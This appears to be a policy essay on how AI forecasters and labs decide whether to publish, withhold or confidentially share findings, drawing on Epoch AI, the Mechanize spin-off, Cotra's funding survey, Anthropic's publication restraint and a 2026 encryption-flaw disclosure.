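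They see little sign, at least in public, that China is already racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had created and promoted almost all of the story that it is. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which would benefit from lighter regulation. American policy hasn't been consistent either. The government let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China, which it probably wouldn't have done if it were determined to win above all else. But if Americans keep announcing a race, China may decide it has to join.

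The same paper also gives a reason to think forecasts can help. Without concrete evidence, politicians are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so underestimate the risk of losing control of it. Their disbelief also makes them less likely to attack a rival's AI programme before it succeeds. A convincing forecast could therefore increase both the demand for precautions and the danger of war.

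Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should combine speed with caution by building a large lead, using part of that lead to make AI safe, and then negotiating international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan assumes China would accept falling behind without starting a war, and that an American government in the lead would still care about safety.

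Governments' responses may depend largely on what a forecast leads them to believe about the winner of an AI race. They have a reason to hurry if they expect the winner to control the world, but winning is worth much less to them if they expect the winner to lose control of its own AI. "AI 2027" included both possibilities, and after reading it Vance was still worried about what China would do if America paused.

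Governments that accept the second possibility could cooperate without first agreeing to slow down. Rendall and colleagues think joint research on AI safety might succeed even if limits on development fail, because the research would give whichever country built superintelligence first a better chance of controlling it.

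## Should forecasters publish, withhold or share selectively?

Forecasters and their funders can decide what to measure, who sees the result and how much of the method to reveal, but not whether a government will treat the forecast as a reason for caution or for haste.

### A funder asks her peers

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra wanted Open Philanthropy to pay researchers to measure what AI agents could do in the real world. She expected this to make superhuman AI arrive sooner, because better measurements might reveal commercial uses that attract investment, or help developers see which experiments had worked. She still thought it was worth doing, because the measurements could convince people that timelines were short, if they were, and would make it possible to tie precautions to measured abilities.

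She wanted to guard against the "unilateralist's curse". When many people could each take a risky step alone, the one who does is likely to be whoever most overestimates its benefits. So she described the plan to 47 senior people who had spent years working full-time on extreme risks from AI, and asked whether it would do more good than harm. Of the 30 who replied, 25 were positive or leaned positive, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Their first instincts were more mixed, with 16 in favour and 11 torn. Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had opposed the plan, 25 of the 47, or 53%, would have supported it.

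One supporter was even more confident about tests of dangerous abilities, which focus more on safety, are easier to interpret and do less to advance AI in general. Nate Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He accepted that people probably need to see what AI can do, but thought the tests might give false reassurance and that nobody had a workable plan for responding when a test revealed a dangerous ability. He preferred work on hard limits to capabilities. Another respondent's answer depended on what the grants funded. He was comfortable with small projects that adapted existing models for less than $1 million, but not with a $5 million run that trained frontier models on a wide range of games.

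A reader objected that an independent party should have designed and run the survey. Cotra had a lot of influence over the field's funding, she had chosen the 47 people herself, her email began "I want to launch", and the replies weren't anonymous. Anyone hoping for a grant had a reason to answer favourably. Cotra had tried to include people from different schools of thought, and she disclosed that she was married to Paul Christiano, whose organisation housed ARC Evals and therefore couldn't receive the money for that team. These steps helped, but an anonymous survey by someone with no grants to give would have been more convincing and hardly more expensive.

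### Epoch AI and its former staff

Epoch AI, founded in 2022, produces this kind of evidence full-time. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in 2025 that reliable evidence about AI should improve debate and decisions elsewhere, and that Epoch AI accepted some downsides to provide it. Epoch AI had published work that plausibly speeds up AI development, including FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of the problems, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until after it had announced the test.

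A critic complained that Epoch AI told investors how valuable AI would be and which bottlenecks to work around, but said little in public about the dangers. Sevilla replied that Epoch's managers had chosen not to discuss risk publicly because they disagreed about it, thought the evidence fell short of what they would normally publish, and didn't want to alienate sceptical readers. He had become more sceptical himself, and nervously favoured slightly faster development. Safety-minded donors were therefore paying for forecasts from people who didn't all share their aims.

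In April 2025 Epoch AI's co-founder Tamay Besiroglu launched Mechanize with two Epoch AI researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes the company's aim to "enable the full automation of the economy" and its estimate of the market, the $60 trillion that the world's workers earn each year. Besiroglu wanted this to happen "as fast as possible", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *New AI Startup Wants to Take Your Job 'as Fast as Possible'*. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called him a traitor. Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI* (2025) describes worries about Epoch AI's reputation and a sarcastic post by one of its directors. Besiroglu argued that automation would make people much richer, and that those whose wages fell could still live on rents, dividends and welfare.

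Short timelines don't explain the decision. On an Epoch AI podcast in early 2025, Erdil said he expected it to take about 35 years for the US economy to grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. He guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20. Many of their critics expected transformative AI much sooner.

Mechanize's product was close to what Epoch AI had been making. The company builds simulated software projects that score the work of coding agents, and developers can use the scores to test and train models (智东西, *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年*, 2026). One test gives an agent 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, an old handheld games console. According to *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (Dina, 2026), Google was discussing a deal worth more than $1.5 billion with the company in August 2026, when it had about 35 staff. Google has since completed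 a deal to hire from the company, and *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (IT之家, 2026) reports that Besiroglu has worked at Google DeepMind since August.

Nobody has shown that the founders used confidential information from Epoch AI, and Google could have bought training environments from other start-ups. The founders did take skill and a reputation with them, but Epoch AI could have lost both even if it had withheld every report.

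### Should funders ask what forecasters will do next?

After the Mechanize launch, one critic argued that organisations like Epoch AI should be more careful about whom they hire. In the critic's view, people speak openly to forecasters because they believe the work will help AI go well, and they will stop if forecasters use what they learn to speed AI up. Doctors, lawyers and company insiders accept limits on how they use what they learn at work. The critic still wanted everyone to listen to the best forecasters, whatever their views, but saw no reason for a charity to pay for knowledge that would help build the technology it feared.

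An Epoch AI employee replied that this was a recipe for an intellectual bubble. An organisation that hires only people who are worried about AI will probably produce worried forecasts, and readers will have good reason to discount them. Another commenter pointed to the former OpenAI staff who left over safety and then criticised the company using what they had learned there. Their criticism would also break a general rule against using knowledge in ways a former employer dislikes. The commenter also asked what information the Mechanize founders had misused, and the critic answered that they were recklessly accelerating AI. That complaint is about what the founders did next, which a confidentiality rule wouldn't have prevented.

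As a compromise, some people proposed that forecasters could hold any view about AI but agree not to start a company that would undermine their employer's mission. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, particularly in California, which bans most non-compete contracts. A strong social norm might also deter the sceptics a forecasting group needs. Others thought Epoch AI's mistake was its choice of projects, such as tests of how well AI can use a computer, which developers can optimise for directly.

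Funders have more control over projects than over careers. They can refuse to pay for a test that also serves as training material, insist that evaluators keep some problems secret, and write narrow rules about confidential data. Screening staff for their beliefs would make forecasts less reliable and might not stop anyone from leaving. Coefficient Giving later approved the $68 million grant to Epoch AI, so it evidently didn't think the departures ruled out further support.

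### Four ways to handle a finding

In a 2023 review, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, looked at how biologists, nuclear scientists and computer security researchers deal with dangerous information. They stress that publication isn't all or nothing. Recent AI findings include examples of four policies:

| Policy | Example | Who learns what | How it can fail |
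|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Epoch AI's index of model capabilities | Everyone sees the scores and the trend | Rivals and investors use it too, and nobody can take it back |
| Conclusions without methods | The December 2026 statement on encryption | Everyone learns that weaknesses exist | Outsiders can't judge how serious they are, and rivals know there is something to find |
| Confidential sharing | The companies' earlier reports to the US government | Chosen agencies get details | News leaks, and defenders who weren't told stay exposed |
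| Silence | The first version of Claude, in 2022 | Only the company's staff | Nobody outside can check the work or prepare |

Full publication lets other people check and reuse the work. Epoch AI's index gives each model a score and a range, such as 156.2 (153.7 to 159.7) for GPT-5.3 Codex, so readers can see when two models are too close to rank. METR later used a version of this index to measure the acceleration at Anthropic. The drawback is clearest when the publication explains how to build more capable models. Wasil and colleagues suggest that the Chinchilla paper may have increased the number of groups able to build powerful language models, though they don't try to measure the effect.

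They also point out that a laboratory can publish a secret later but can't withdraw a publication. That is a good reason to wait when in doubt, but a weaker one when the finding is a warning, because defenders can't recover the months they spent unaware of it.

The second policy, used in METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic, had a rough public test in the first week of December 2026. Rumours were spreading that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a mathematical problem with implications for encryption. On the Monday, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some of the newer, quantum-resistant encryption. On the Wednesday, the NSA issued a public warning, and a second official statement played down the immediate threat. Even security experts struggled to tell how bad the situation was, according to Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) in *The world is not ending*. Shares in cybersecurity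 companies rose sharply.

On the Saturday, Anthropic and OpenAI explained that the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning didn't affect the new standards and were unrelated to Anthropic's earlier announcement. Neither fact helps an attacker much, and including both in the first warning could have prevented some of the confusion. The companies are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

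A forecaster can similarly publish a timeline with a probability for each year and the general reasons for it, while withholding any ideas about which techniques might work well together. Readers then have to take part of the reasoning on trust. If the forecaster shows the withheld part to someone whom both they and the readers trust, that person can at least confirm that it exists and is worth hiding.

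Confidential sharing worked best in Ding's model, and when OpenAI and Anthropic found cryptography flaws, it gave the US government time to prepare before the public warning. Britain's cyber agency learned of the flaws from the NSA, and its technical chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But the *Financial Times* linked the two companies to the discovery two days before they confirmed it. The companies had also found the flaws separately, which suggests that others could find them too.

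Secrecy is more useful when defenders can act quickly. Suppose outsiders have a 50% chance each year of making the same discovery. The chance that one of them makes it before a repair is finished is 29% if the repair takes six months and 94% if it takes four years. Confidential sharing therefore suits a software flaw that one company can fix quickly much better than a general forecast of human-level AI, where no small group of defenders can fix the problem. Cotra limited the early circulation of her biological anchors report to avoid spreading errors, not to give anyone a head start.

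Wasil and colleagues recommend that each laboratory set up a review board of safety and security staff to make these decisions. Researchers could store sensitive findings in private, time-stamped archives to prove later who was first. Leo Szilard's 1939 plan protected credit in a similar way but collapsed when one group refused to join, and AI laboratories compete for far more money than physicists did then.

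### Is Anthropic still holding back?

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the clearest public case by an AI company for withholding its work. Anthropic wrote that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable "because we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It also aimed to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. It trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to users once the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

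Anthropic's restraint in publishing research seems largely intact, but the company now has a strong commercial reason for it. In November 2026 it showed prospective shareholders a video about its "compute multipliers", which are discoveries that let it train a model with less computing power (a quarter as much, for a fourfold multiplier). According to Willison's transcript, Anthropic called these discoveries a competitive advantage that is "hard to replicate". A company that wanted only to protect its profits would also keep them secret, so the secrecy is no longer much evidence of Anthropic's motives.

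Anthropic no longer holds back from demonstrating capabilities. That same month, Willison noted that its newest public model ranked first on the Artificial Analysis index. A commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* recalled an employee saying in 2023 that the company wanted to stay near the front but not at it, to avoid fueling a race. In *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critic alleges more broadly that Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave investors and staff this impression, then released models that advanced the frontier without clearly acknowledging that the policy had changed. In the 2023 document itself, Anthropic promised only to be thoughtful, so the charge of a broken promise rests mainly on private conversations. Still, anyone who read the document in 2023 and expected Anthropic to hold back its best models for long would have been wrong.

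### Do decision-makers already know enough?

Elmore thinks that most new work on timelines isn't worth doing. In April 2025 she argued that people worried about AI had known for at least two years that the danger was too great and too close, and should choose a plan that works on any timeline. Her own plan is to campaign for a pause. She had seen people abandon promising projects because the work might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for quicker projects that were worse. She also thought they forgot that a project can do good before it is finished. For example, a doctoral student can start organising other students long before graduating.

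Several readers replied that Elmore was describing a small circle of people who had read about AI for years. They said most people, including many who will make the most important decisions, didn't expect such powerful AI within a decade or hadn't taken the idea in. One reader said that well-supported forecasts had already drawn attention within governments to the risks. Elmore agreed that many people still needed to learn about the danger, but thought timelines were a poor way to teach them, because forecasts can cause panic and lead people to argue about the date instead of facing the evidence.

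Her critics also listed decisions that depend on the date. Someone who wants to influence the US government needs to know whether the current administration will make the key choices, and a donor needs to know how fast to spend. Under the simple spending rule described earlier, a funder who sees an even chance of transformative AI within five years should spend 12.9% of the remaining money each year, compared with 9.4% for seven years. That difference matters to a large foundation. But adding three months to the five years lowers the figure only to 12.4%, so Elmore is right that small updates shouldn't change many plans.

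Another timeline estimate is therefore of little use to a safety researcher who already expects powerful AI soon, but it may be very useful to a minister who has never seen the evidence. Forecasters who want to reach the minister should probably spend less time refining the date and more time explaining what AI can already do. They also risk losing that audience if they confidently predict a near date and are wrong.

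### What should tip a decision?

How much builders would learn from a forecast is the most useful thing to find out before publishing it. A forecaster can test this by asking a few engineers at different companies to guess the result before they see it. If their guesses are close, builders will learn little from publication.

Publication does more good if the forecaster can name people who would act on the finding and say how long they need. A forecaster who can list software makers able to fix a flaw within a month has a much stronger reason to publish than one who says only that policymakers should know.

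How much of the method is published also matters. A score shows that something is possible, a full set of test problems gives developers a target, and a training technique lets them copy the result. An evaluator can often publish the score and keep the problems private.

Applied to four kinds of finding, these considerations lead to different choices:

| Finding | New to builders? | Useful to defenders? | Reveals a method? | Sensible choice |
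|---|---|---|---|---|
| A timeline based on public trends | Slightly | For long-term planning | No | Publish it |
| A released model can find serious software flaws | Mostly to rivals | Yes, within weeks | Only if the prompts are included | Tell the software makers, then publish the result |
| An unreleased model weakens common encryption | Yes | Yes, but repairs take much longer | Its existence is a clue | Tell governments and major software makers, then warn everyone without the method |
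| A technique makes training four times cheaper | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Withhold it |

The encryption case is the hardest because the finding is both new to builders and useful to defenders. How soon the public hears should depend on how long the repair will take. If millions of organisations have to replace their software, most can't start until they hear about the weakness, and every month of secrecy gives another laboratory time to find it.
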